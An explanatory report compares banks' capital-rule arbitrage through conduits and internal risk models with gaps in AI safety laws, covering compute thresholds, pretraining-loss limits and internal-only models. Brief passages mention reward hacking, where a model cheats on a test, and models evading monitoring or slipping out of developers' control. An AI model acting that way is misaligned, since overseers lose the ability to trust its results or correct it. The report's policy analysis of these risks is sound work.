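Banks could also protect investors without giving a legal guarantee. A bank that securitised its credit card balances could agree that if too many cardholders stopped paying, investors would be repaid early from the remaining cardholders' payments. The bank would then have to fund new card spending itself, just as its customers were struggling to pay. America's four federal bank and thrift regulators proposed a capital charge for such arrangements in 2003 but dropped it from their final rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines*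 (OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS, 2004).

### How a conduit worked

Conduits reduced the capital requirement the most. If a manufacturer wants to borrow $100m for four years, its bank can set up and manage a conduit with almost no capital of its own. The conduit lends the money in the bank's place, or buys a loan that the bank has already made. It raises the $100m by selling 30-day notes, called asset-backed commercial paper, mostly to money market funds, which invest other people's cash in very safe short-term debt. Each time the notes fall due, the conduit repays them by selling new ones, which happens almost fifty times before the manufacturer repays the loan.

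A money market fund would not normally lend to a shell company on these terms, so the bank promises to supply the cash if the conduit cannot sell new notes. In return, the bank charges a fee or keeps whatever the conduit earns after paying its investors.

The Basel Committee had foreseen promises of this kind and wrote in 1988 that it was "of great importance" for the rule to cover all off-balance-sheet activity. Under the Accord, a bank multiplied the amount it had promised by a "credit conversion factor" and then applied the borrower's risk weight. The factor was 100% for a guarantee that replaced a loan and 50% for most commitments to lend that lasted more than a year. It was zero for commitments of up to a year, which the Committee thought generally carried little risk, so a bank could avoid holding capital against a commitment by making it for 364 days and then renewing it.

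| How the bank backs the $100m company loan | Conversion factor | Risk-weighted amount | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the loan itself | None needed | $100m | $8m |
| Guarantees the conduit's notes in full | 100% | $100m | $8m |
| Promises cash for more than a year | 50% | $50m | $4m |
| Promises cash for up to a year, 1988 rule | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Promises cash for up to a year, US rule from September 2004 | 10% | $10m | $0.8m |

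Most banks had to hold slightly more capital than the zero in this example. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) reports that a typical conduit also had a full guarantee on 5% to 10% of its assets, which would add $0.4m to $0.8m here.

The short promise was supposed to cover only a shortage of cash, so the bank did not have to pay if the conduit's assets were in default. But the contracts defined default by measures that moved slowly, such as a credit rating falling below investment grade or the share of late payments passing a set level. The notes usually fell due within weeks, so investors who saw trouble coming could take their money out before anyone declared a default. If the manufacturer's loan had lost a tenth of its value by then, the bank would have to pay $100m for a loan worth $90m, losing $10m against which it had held $0.8m of capital.

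The American regulators wrote in their 2004 rule that such a promise exposed a bank to credit risk however short its term. They had first proposed a conversion factor of 20%. Seven commenters thought this was too high, and one warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign banks and nonbanks. The regulators said they generally agreed and cut the factor to 10%, adding that this was closer to the capital banks themselves set aside for the risk. The fear of competitive disadvantage, which had helped to produce a common minimum in 1988, had now helped to halve a proposed requirement.

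The same rule let banks permanently leave conduit assets out of their risk-weighted assets, even where new accounting standards put those assets on the balance sheet. American banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which counted any conduit assets on the balance sheet. Banks kept these assets off the balance sheet by selling an outside investor a note that absorbed the conduit's expected loss, while the bank kept the risk of larger losses. One industry group estimated that these notes came to only about 0.1% of conduit assets. Citibank restructured two large conduits in this way and was left with less than $1bn of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

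### The run of August 2007

Acharya and colleagues collected reports by the rating agency Moody's on all 938 conduits it rated between 2001 and 2009, and combined them with records of nearly 778,000 sales of conduit paper in the United States. The amount of paper outstanding rose from $650bn in January 2004 to $1.3tn in July 2007, more than the stock of US Treasury bills at the time. Commercial banks sponsored about three quarters of it. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93bn of paper, slightly more than the bank's core capital. At the Dutch bank ABN Amro, conduit paper was more than twice core capital.

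On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Many investors stopped buying new paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833bn.

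What investors got back depended on the type of guarantee:

| Guarantee | When the sponsor had to pay | Paper outstanding, January 2007 | Share that defaulted by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Whatever the assets were worth | $160bn | 0% |
| Liquidity (the short promise described above) | Unless the assets were already in default | $753bn | 0% |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $231bn | 7.4% |
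| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the conduit also issued longer-term debt with no guarantee | $93bn | 16.6% |

Investors with a liquidity guarantee did just as well as those with a credit guarantee. Overall, conduits repaid 97.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007, so the losses on the assets fell mainly on the sponsors. Few banks published figures, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. On that assumption, sponsors lost $68bn to $204bn, and outside investors lost $1.7bn to $5.2bn. Commercial banks bore $51.5bn to $154.4bn of the sponsors' losses. These totals are rough, but the split between sponsors and investors is much more reliable because it is based on records of who got repaid.

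Share prices also suggest that banks kept the risk. Over the three days around August 9, a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity lost about 1.1 percentage points more of its market value than a similar bank with no conduits. In the seven months before the run, exposure to conduits had made no measurable difference.

The guarantees ruined a few banks. The German state bank Sachsen Landesbank had $1.3bn of core capital and had sponsored $12.5bn of conduit paper, so a loss of just over 10% on the assets would have used up all its capital. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a rescue on August 17. The larger sponsors survived the first months, but their losses weakened them for the rest of the crisis.

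### Arbitrage or ordinary business

Securitisation also has sound purposes. A bank that lends mostly in one region can sell some of its loans to investors elsewhere, so a local slump harms it less. Conduits gave companies cheap short-term funding and gave money market funds a place to put their cash. Even the guarantees could be defended, because a bank knows more about its borrowers than a money market fund does and will choose loans more carefully if it bears the losses. The American regulators believed that sponsors' risks were usually limited, partly because companies selling assets to a conduit often provided extra collateral.

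Jones, too, saw some benefit in capital arbitrage, which let banks keep serving safe borrowers when the rule required far more capital than a loan's risk justified. On this view, moving the multinational's loan off the balance sheet corrects a mistake in the risk weights. The argument is weaker for conduits, because the capital required for them often fell close to zero, and few loans are safe enough to justify that.

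The pattern of losses rules out the explanation that banks used these conduits to pass risk to investors. Banks may still have kept the risk to give themselves a reason to choose loans carefully. To test whether they wanted to save capital instead, Acharya and colleagues compared the two strongest guarantees, credit and liquidity. Both supported the same kind of business and gave investors almost the same protection, but only the liquidity guarantee reduced the capital a bank had to hold. Either would have served a bank that mainly wanted cheap funding or a reason to lend carefully.

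Among 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006, those with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was 2.6 percentage points higher, its liquidity-guaranteed paper was lower by about 10% of its equity, a large difference given that such paper averaged only 25% of equity across all the banks. Credit guarantees had no significant relationship with the ratio, but these banks had so little credit-guaranteed paper, under 2% of equity on average, that a real pattern would have been hard to detect. The small amount also shows that commercial banks, offered two nearly identical guarantees, overwhelmingly chose the one that required less capital.

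The timing also fits. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when American accounting authorities began to review off-balance-sheet vehicles after the energy company Enron collapsed. It took off again in late 2004, once regulators had settled on the 10% factor. Credit of every kind was booming by then, so the dates alone prove little. But the growth in liquidity guarantees came from commercial banks, with no similar increase at mortgage lenders and specialist finance firms, which did not face the same capital rules. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

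Acharya and colleagues estimated whether conduits would have been profitable without the capital saving. The few banks that published figures earned about 0.1% a year on the amounts they had promised. If shareholders want a return five percentage points higher than lenders do, holding 8% capital costs 0.4% a year, so a conduit with a full requirement would have lost 0.3% a year. But this assumes that the assets had a 100% risk weight. Many conduits held top-rated securities, which had a 20% weight in the United States by 2004. For those, the full requirement would have cost 0.08% a year, and the conduit could still have made a small profit.

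Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for conduits in the 2012 version of their paper and "an important motive" in the published version. The softer wording fits the evidence better. Capital rules determined which guarantee banks chose, but it is harder to know how much of the $1.3tn would have existed without them.

### Letting banks measure their own risk

To counter cherry-picking, the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision introduced finer risk weights in Basel II and based them on large banks' own estimates. For company loans, a bank using the "foundation" version estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A bank using the "advanced" version also estimated how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of that amount the bank would lose.

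The Committee's formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement. It started from the loss in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and subtracted the average loss, which a bank should cover from its income and provisions. For company loans that run for two and a half years and lose 45% of their value in a default, the formula gives these results:

| Bank's estimate of the yearly default rate | Capital needed for $100m of loans |
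|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.4m |
| 0.5% | $5.6m |
| 1.0% | $7.4m |
| 1.5% | $8.4m |
| 5.0% | $12.0m |

A bank had less reason to sell its safest loans, since a loan to the multinational might now need $2.4m of capital instead of $8m. But it could now also cut the requirement by $1m without changing any loans, by lowering its estimate from 1.5% to 1.0%.

Banks' estimates for the same borrowers differed considerably. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banks assessed the same exposures to governments, banks and big companies. The Committee then calculated how far each bank's capital ratio would move from 10% if it used the median bank's risk weights instead of its own. For 22 banks, the ratio would change by less than one percentage point. For the most extreme banks, it would change by about two points, so two banks both reporting 10% might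 really be closer to 8% and 12%.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but disagreed about how risky the whole group was, and especially about how much they would lose in a default. This is understandable, because governments and very large companies rarely default, so banks had little data for their estimates. Estimates varied most for governments and least for companies. The Committee also examined average risk weights at more than 100 banks and attributed up to three quarters of the variation to real differences in what the banks owned, so a low average risk weight is poor evidence of manipulation.

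*The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically understated the risk of their loans, and did so more when they had more to gain. Honest disagreement should produce estimates that are too high about as often as too low. The banks moved their loans to the new model-based approach in stages from 2007, which let the researchers compare loans under the old and new systems. A 2014 version of the study found that predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual rates. If the true rate was 1.5%, errors of that size would reduce the capital behind $100m of loans from $8.4m to between $5.6m and $7.4m.

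The deep recession in these years would have made almost any forecast of defaults too low, but it doesn't explain why the errors were larger where the reward was larger. The 2014 version also reported that banks charged higher interest on loans made under the new approach, even though their risk weights were lower. This suggests that loan officers knew about risks that the regulatory estimates left out.

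*Variability in risk-weighted assets*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, adds some supporting evidence from a wider group of banks. It links greater variability to opaque assets such as derivatives, which are hard to value, and to how tightly capital requirements constrain a bank. It also finds that Basel III's output floor helps reduce excess variability.

Internal models have performed reasonably well for some types of loans. The Basel Committee (2016) studied household and small-business loans at 35 major banks and found that estimated default rates matched actual rates reasonably well on average. Banks make many of these loans and see many defaults, so they have far more data, and supervisors can check the estimates against results. Errors in opposite directions at different banks could still cancel out in the average. *Time to Go Beyond RWA Variability for IRB Banks* defends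 the models as part of how banks manage risk and objects to judging them by simple comparisons between banks.

Internal models also gave large banks an advantage over small ones. The models are expensive to build and get approved, so mainly large banks used them. For a very safe $100m loan to a borrower with no credit rating, a large bank might need $2.4m of capital, while a small bank using the standard weights could need $8m. Behn and colleagues found that large banks gained from the reform at the expense of smaller ones, although all of them were complying with Basel II.

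## How AI developers could meet a safety rule while keeping the risk

The banks that sponsored conduits kept most of the risk and still met the Basel ratio, because the ratio barely counted the guarantees they had given. An AI developer could likewise fully comply with a safety rule that doesn't cover its riskiest work. The evidence for this is much thinner than for banks, because California's SB 53 is less than a year old and there are no AI records like those that showed who bore the conduits' losses. Some gaps in the rules are already visible, but the claim that developers will change their plans to use them is still a prediction.

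### Why laws count training compute

Legislators wanted to identify the most capable models before anyone could test them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out the case for training compute in 2024. Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable. Outsiders can also check the figure, at least roughly, from the chips a developer used and how long it ran them. And a developer can estimate it in advance with a rule of thumb:

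training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 20 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer knows before training starts that the model will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not California's 10^26.

Heim and Koessler called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter, then test the models it picked out before deciding what their developers must do. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds. California has a process for this, in which its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. The department says it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on both counts, but a capability test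 does badly on the first because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

The single risk weight for company loans was likewise easy for supervisors to check but revealed little about the borrower.

### What the count leaves out

A developer can make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its training compute. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then uses its answers to train a small model with 2 × 10^25. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability, and customers will use it instead because it costs less to run. California's definition does not mention distillation, so on a plain reading only the large model is a "frontier model".

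Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, raises a similar problem. Generating it can take a lot of computation, but that happens before the new model's training run begins. The EU has partly closed this gap with a recital in the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, that counts synthetic data generation toward a model's cumulative compute.

Training compute excludes the computation a model uses after training, when it works on a task. If a model solves a hard programming problem in 10% of attempts, makes 20 independent attempts and can test each program, its chance of finding a working one is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Someone who can run 20 attempts has a much more capable system, though the model's training compute is the same. Models that reason at length before answering benefit similarly.

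### Frontier models below the threshold

Training methods have also become more efficient, and this has already affected which models the state laws cover. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That figure covers all stages of training, according to a forum post that cites a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

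A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model" under California or New York law. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could therefore be the most capable on the market and need no report. Anthropic might well publish one voluntarily, since it published safety reports on its models before the law existed.

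Anthropic is probably still covered, because one model above the threshold is enough and "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that they did. But before Kaplan's disclosure, it seemed unlikely that a company could reach the frontier without ever crossing 10^26. A company that did so would be outside both state laws, however large its revenue.

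Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its compute down to avoid these laws. It supported SB 53, and cheaper training saves money with or without a law. The loss of coverage is the same as with leakage, but the cause is an outdated threshold rather than a response to the rule.

Lowering the threshold helps for a while. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach a given capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, and would soon fall below even the EU's threshold. Each time regulators lower the threshold, they also bring in more models that are less capable than the best of their time.

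David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has a different objection to a threshold of 10^25. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argues that it would burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones, and puts leading models at around 10^27 operations. Kaplan's disclosure, published a few days later, weakens that estimate, because some frontier models used less than a tenth as much compute. The concern about small developers is reasonable for a rule based on compute alone, but it applies much less to Anthropic's proposal, which also has a size test.

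### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed measuring what training achieves instead of how much computation it takes. A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Its pretraining loss is the average, over text it has not seen before, of:

−ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. A lower loss is better. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

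In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, a fall in loss is a sign of growing ability in general, including abilities that nobody is testing for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), and expects the main ways of auditing models to work less well by then. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would therefore commit to "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

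A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on compute because it would not go out of date in the way that California's threshold has. If a developer finds a method that gets twice as much from each operation, the model's loss falls even though its compute doesn't change.

OpenAI published loss figures to support the proposal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyses them. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the earlier pace and about fifteen months at the recent one. The change may be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher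 Toby Ord suspects it is and that OpenAI admits the test sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

### Why a limit could push work into reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This can make the model much better at mathematics or programming while hardly changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan illustrated the point with OpenAI's own models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

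| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came after pretraining.

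Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could lead developers to pretrain smaller models and then apply more reinforcement learning. The concern, as Lorica (2026) summarises it in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. It rewards results, so a model can learn to score highly in ways its developer did not intend, such as cheating on a test instead of solving the problem.

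Risk weights gave a bank short of capital a reason to swap company loans for government bonds, and a loss limit would give AI developers a similar incentive. It would in effect give improvements from pretraining a full weight and improvements from reinforcement learning a weight of zero. A developer near the limit would break its commitment by gaining ten points of capability from pretraining, but not by gaining the same ten points from reinforcement learning. It would therefore choose reinforcement learning, even if the resulting model were harder to control.

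A bank's capital requirement rises with every loan, though, while a loss limit has no effect on a developer until the developer nears it. The distortion would therefore start late and then be strong. Reinforcement learning also builds on pretraining, whereas government bonds do not build on company loans. If each round of reinforcement learning brings smaller gains without a better pretrained model, the limit would slow both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Much of the disagreement about the proposal is over how much reinforcement learning can improve existing pretrained models.

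The table shows that developers can gain a lot of capability without lowering loss. No limit of this kind has ever existed, so the table can't show whether one would make them do this more. OpenAI and Anthropic moved heavily into reinforcement learning because it worked.

Kaplan's criticism also applies less to OpenAI's proposal, since both companies accept that loss alone is not enough. Pachocki listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses and wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan supports sharing loss data and would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

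### Comparing two companies' figures

A common limit on loss also requires a common scale, because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens, its model's loss is 0.92 per token. If the other divides it into 160, its model's loss is 0.75. The second model would look far better and be much closer to a limit of 0.70.

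Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a per-token limit would restrict Anthropic sooner. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to dislike such a limit, but that doesn't affect its evidence about reinforcement learning. Kaplan cautions that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Bank regulators had the same problem, because two banks could report the same capital ratio under different accounting rules. The token problem is easier to fix, because an assessor can divide the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens.

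### The AI Futures Project's assessment

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, examined a simple version of the proposal in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concluded that this would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI development. They think an outside party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing companies. They worry more that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then probably build smarter successors despite the limit.

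They also think developers could manipulate loss by making a model predict text badly in some trivial respect without making it less capable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, they might struggle to tell manipulation from an honest change of method. A company might have good technical reasons to train its models on something other than predicting the next token, which would make its old and new losses impossible to compare. Bank supervisors had the same difficulty when banks' internal models produced low estimates of risk.

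A limit would also let researchers keep discovering better training methods that nobody could yet use in a large model. If the limit ended or one company broke it, applying all the accumulated methods at once could make progress jump. Someone could also steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang and note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. They still think the delay is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, which OpenAI's proposal did not specify. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

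### Models that stay inside the company

A rule can also miss a model because of where the developer uses it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 requires "a transparency report for each released model". A developer does not have to publish a report for a model it uses only inside the company.

Developers already have internal models that are ahead of their public ones. Faisal reports that the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve comes from its most capable internal system, which is unreleased. Mowshowitz describes a similar gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next model. Models can also harm outsiders during internal testing, as the Hugging Face hack showed. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

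It is less clear whether safety rules will lead developers to keep models internal for longer. Every model is internal while its developer tests it, and some may stay internal because they are too expensive to sell or too valuable to show to competitors. A rule triggered by release adds another reason to keep models internal. Suppose a developer must test a model for eight weeks before releasing it, and no rule restricts internal use. During those eight weeks, the developer can use the model to help design its successor. Requiring sixteen weeks of testing would double this head start, and the public would know less about what the best models can do.

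Current laws only partly cover internal use. California and New York both require large frontier developers to address it in their safety frameworks. California also requires them to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1bn in damage. California's law exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public may not learn about the risk. It also sets no standard for the assessments, so a developer that assesses its risks less thoroughly has less to report.

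In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have some duties while they are still building a model. But Mehta (2026) finds in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that internal tools a company never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime.

The compute threshold makes the problem worse. A large developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and use it only for AI research. The model would fall below the threshold in California and New York, so the duties on internal use would not apply to it. It would be above the EU threshold, but the developer would never put it on the market. It could be one of the most capable models in the world and still fall outside the main duties of all three laws. Ziosi and colleagues do not make this calculation in their Carnegie report, but they say that California still needs to respond to the possibility of AI fully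 automating AI research.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers could count conduits using records of ratings and note sales. An AI model used only inside the company that developed it creates no such records, so outsiders mostly know what the developer chooses to tell them.

Anthropic has begun to publish some figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees the actions of its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have.

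An earlier review shows how much can stay confidential even when evaluators have good access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it removed information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, particularly for anyone who worries about a race, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the conclusions. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

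### Mehta's proposal for internal models

Mehta compares the oversight of advanced AI with bank regulation before 2008. At that time, supervisors examined banks one at a time and paid too little attention to risks that many banks shared. AI developers likewise test one model at a time. A trick that gets past the safeguards of one company's AI agent may work on similar agents elsewhere, and it could spread before any company finishes its review. Mehta also says that a developer that discovers a dangerous capability has no set route for alerting the people who could defend against it.

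Mehta's proposal applies first to models that developers use internally, because these are often the most capable versions and among the least governed. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that developers are losing control of a model to a government clearing house. The clearing house would pass each report to a group of specialists in an area such as cyberattacks or biological threats, who would have agreed in advance how to respond. Borrowing from Basel III, Mehta would also require stronger safeguards for models with higher risk scores, much as banks need more capital for riskier assets.

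The system would begin as a voluntary pilot, since the two US agencies that Mehta suggests for the job have no power to compel reports. It is still only a design, and Mehta would first test it in simulated emergencies. It would also need a good measure of risk. Mehta's main score multiplies a model's "effective" training compute by how autonomously it can act and by how many systems and people it can affect. A model sealed off from other systems would otherwise score close to zero however capable it was, so Mehta sets a minimum for the last factor. All of these inputs are estimates, and the developer would have to supply much of the information behind them, just as supervisors under Basel II relied on banks' own figures for the risk of their loans.

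## How lending moved from banks to nonbanks

A bank that sponsored a conduit usually kept the risk of the loans it moved there. Lending can also leave the bank entirely, when the bank sells a loan outright or a nonbank lends to a borrower the bank turned away. Most economists who have studied this leakage in the United States find that bank rules pushed some lending out of banks, but the amount varies widely between markets.

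### How a higher requirement moves a loan

In the earlier comparison of funding costs, a $100m loan cost a bank 5.8% a year to fund with $8m of capital. If the regulator raises the requirement to $10m, the cost rises to 6.0%. A finance company that can fund the same loan for 5.9% can then compete with the bank, which it could not do before.

If the finance company's cost were 6.5%, the bank would keep the loan and could pass the extra 0.2 points on to the borrower. A higher requirement therefore mainly moves loans where nonbanks were already close competitors.

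The requirement also affects loans a bank already owns. A bank with $9m of capital and $100m of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 9%. To reach 10%, it can raise $1m of new capital or sell $10m of company loans. Selling is often quicker, and when investors are nervous it may be the only choice. The loans move outside the regulatory perimeter only if the buyer is a nonbank rather than another bank with spare capital.

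### Who bought the banks' company loans

Large companies often borrow through syndicated loans, in which several lenders each take a share. Nonbanks provided about 20% of the money in American syndicated term loans in 1993 and about 70% in 2014. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether pressure on banks' capital contributed to this change. It used a confidential register in which US regulators record each year who owns the shares of syndicated loans over $20m.

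A bank may sell a loan because the borrower is in trouble, even if the bank has plenty of capital. To account for this, the researchers compared banks that owned shares of the same loan in the same year, since a troubled borrower would give them all the same reason to sell. Between 2002 and 2014, a bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower was about 0.16 points more likely to sell some or all of its share within a year. For loans that examiners had criticised, which can require more capital, the figure was 0.5 points. The effect was also larger when banks were struggling to borrow. Still, it was small compared with the 37% of loan shares that banks reduced in an average year.

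Among term loan sales by banks that could be matched to a single buyer, the buyer was a nonbank about two thirds of the time. The most common buyers were collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which buy company loans with money raised by selling securities. Credit lines, which let a company borrow when it needs to, mostly stayed with banks, as other banks bought 92% of those that banks sold.

Nonbank money also made up a larger share of loans from weaker banks. The share averaged 23%, and it was 3.25 percentage points higher where the banks' average capital ratio was 2.1 percentage points lower. This result is less reliable than the first because it compares different loans.

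A better test came in June 2012, when US regulators proposed a version of Basel III that was unexpectedly harsh on mortgage servicing rights, which entitle a bank to a fee for collecting mortgage payments. Banks with many of these rights now looked short of capital for a reason unrelated to their company loans. In the next quarter, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely than other banks to sell a share of a given loan (the average rate was 2.5%). The nonbank share rose by 0.6 percentage points more in loans where these banks were among the lenders than in other loans.

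This is good evidence that a capital rule can cause leakage, but the amounts are modest. The paper does give one much larger figure, a 9.5 percentage point rise in the nonbank share for each extra percentage point of capital requirement, but the regression behind it appears to imply a rise of only about 0.1 points.

Capital pressure also seems too weak to explain the whole rise in nonbank share from 20% to 70%. In the comparison between loans, each one-point drop in a bank's capital ratio went with a rise of about 1.5 points in nonbank share. At that rate, banks' capital ratios would have had to fall by more than 30 points, but many banks started with ratios of only about 10%. This is only a rough check, because a comparison between loans can't capture all of a rule's effects on a whole market. But nonbanks gained share fastest between 2002 and 2006, several years before Basel III.

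### How nonbank loans fared in 2008

Irani and colleagues also followed 6,439 loans outstanding at the end of 2006 through the crisis. They divided many of the nonbanks into two groups by how stable their funding was. Insurers and pension funds had stable funding because few of their customers could demand money at short notice. Broker-dealers, hedge funds and other investment funds had fragile funding because their lenders or investors could withdraw quickly.

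By the end of 2008, 66% of the loans had disappeared from the register, some because borrowers had repaid them and others because lenders would not renew them. A loan with 10 percentage points more of its funding from fragile nonbanks was 4.2 percentage points more likely to disappear. Companies did not replace the lost funding with other syndicated loans. Publicly listed companies that had relied more on nonbanks also had slower growth in total debt and employment.

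Money from stable nonbanks had no significant effect on whether a loan survived. During 2008 these lenders bought more loans than they sold:

| Nonbank lenders | Loans sold in 2008, as a share of earlier holdings | Loans bought in 2008, as a share of earlier holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers and pension funds | 6.5% | 13.2% |
| Broker-dealers, hedge funds and other investment funds | 9.9% | 9.2% |

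Loan prices followed the same pattern. Among the 116 loans with price quotes, the average price fell by 8.8 percentage points between 2007 and 2008. Loans with a nonbank share 34 percentage points higher fell by 1.7 points more, and the extra drop again came from the fragile lenders.

The researchers found no sign among listed companies that nonbanks had chosen riskier borrowers, before or during the crisis, though they could not rule it out. A bigger gap is that the study leaves CLOs, the largest group of nonbank lenders, out of both categories, because the researchers did not know when CLOs had to repay their investors. The study also leaves open whether borrowers were worse off overall, since nonbank money may have helped them in ways the researchers did not measure.

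### Regulation and technology in the mortgage market

Nonbanks' share of new American home loans roughly doubled between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, tries to measure how much each cause contributed to this growth. It compares areas where the regulatory burden on local banks rose more with areas where it rose less. Banks cut their lending more where the burden rose more, and nonbanks filled part of the gap.

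The economists then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate how much each cause contributed. They attributed about 60% of nonbanks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology, mainly the online application systems of "fintech" lenders. If nonbanks' share had risen from 25% to 50%, for example, regulation would account for about 15 of the 25 percentage points.

The split is an estimate that depends on the model. A 2017 draft put the figures at up to 55% for regulation and 35% for technology, according to Chicago Booth's *What’s Driving the Growth in ‘Shadow Banking’*. "Regulation" here includes higher capital requirements and the harsher treatment of mortgage servicing rights, but also lawsuits over earlier mortgages and a change of supervisor for some lenders, so the 60% doesn't measure the effect of capital rules alone.

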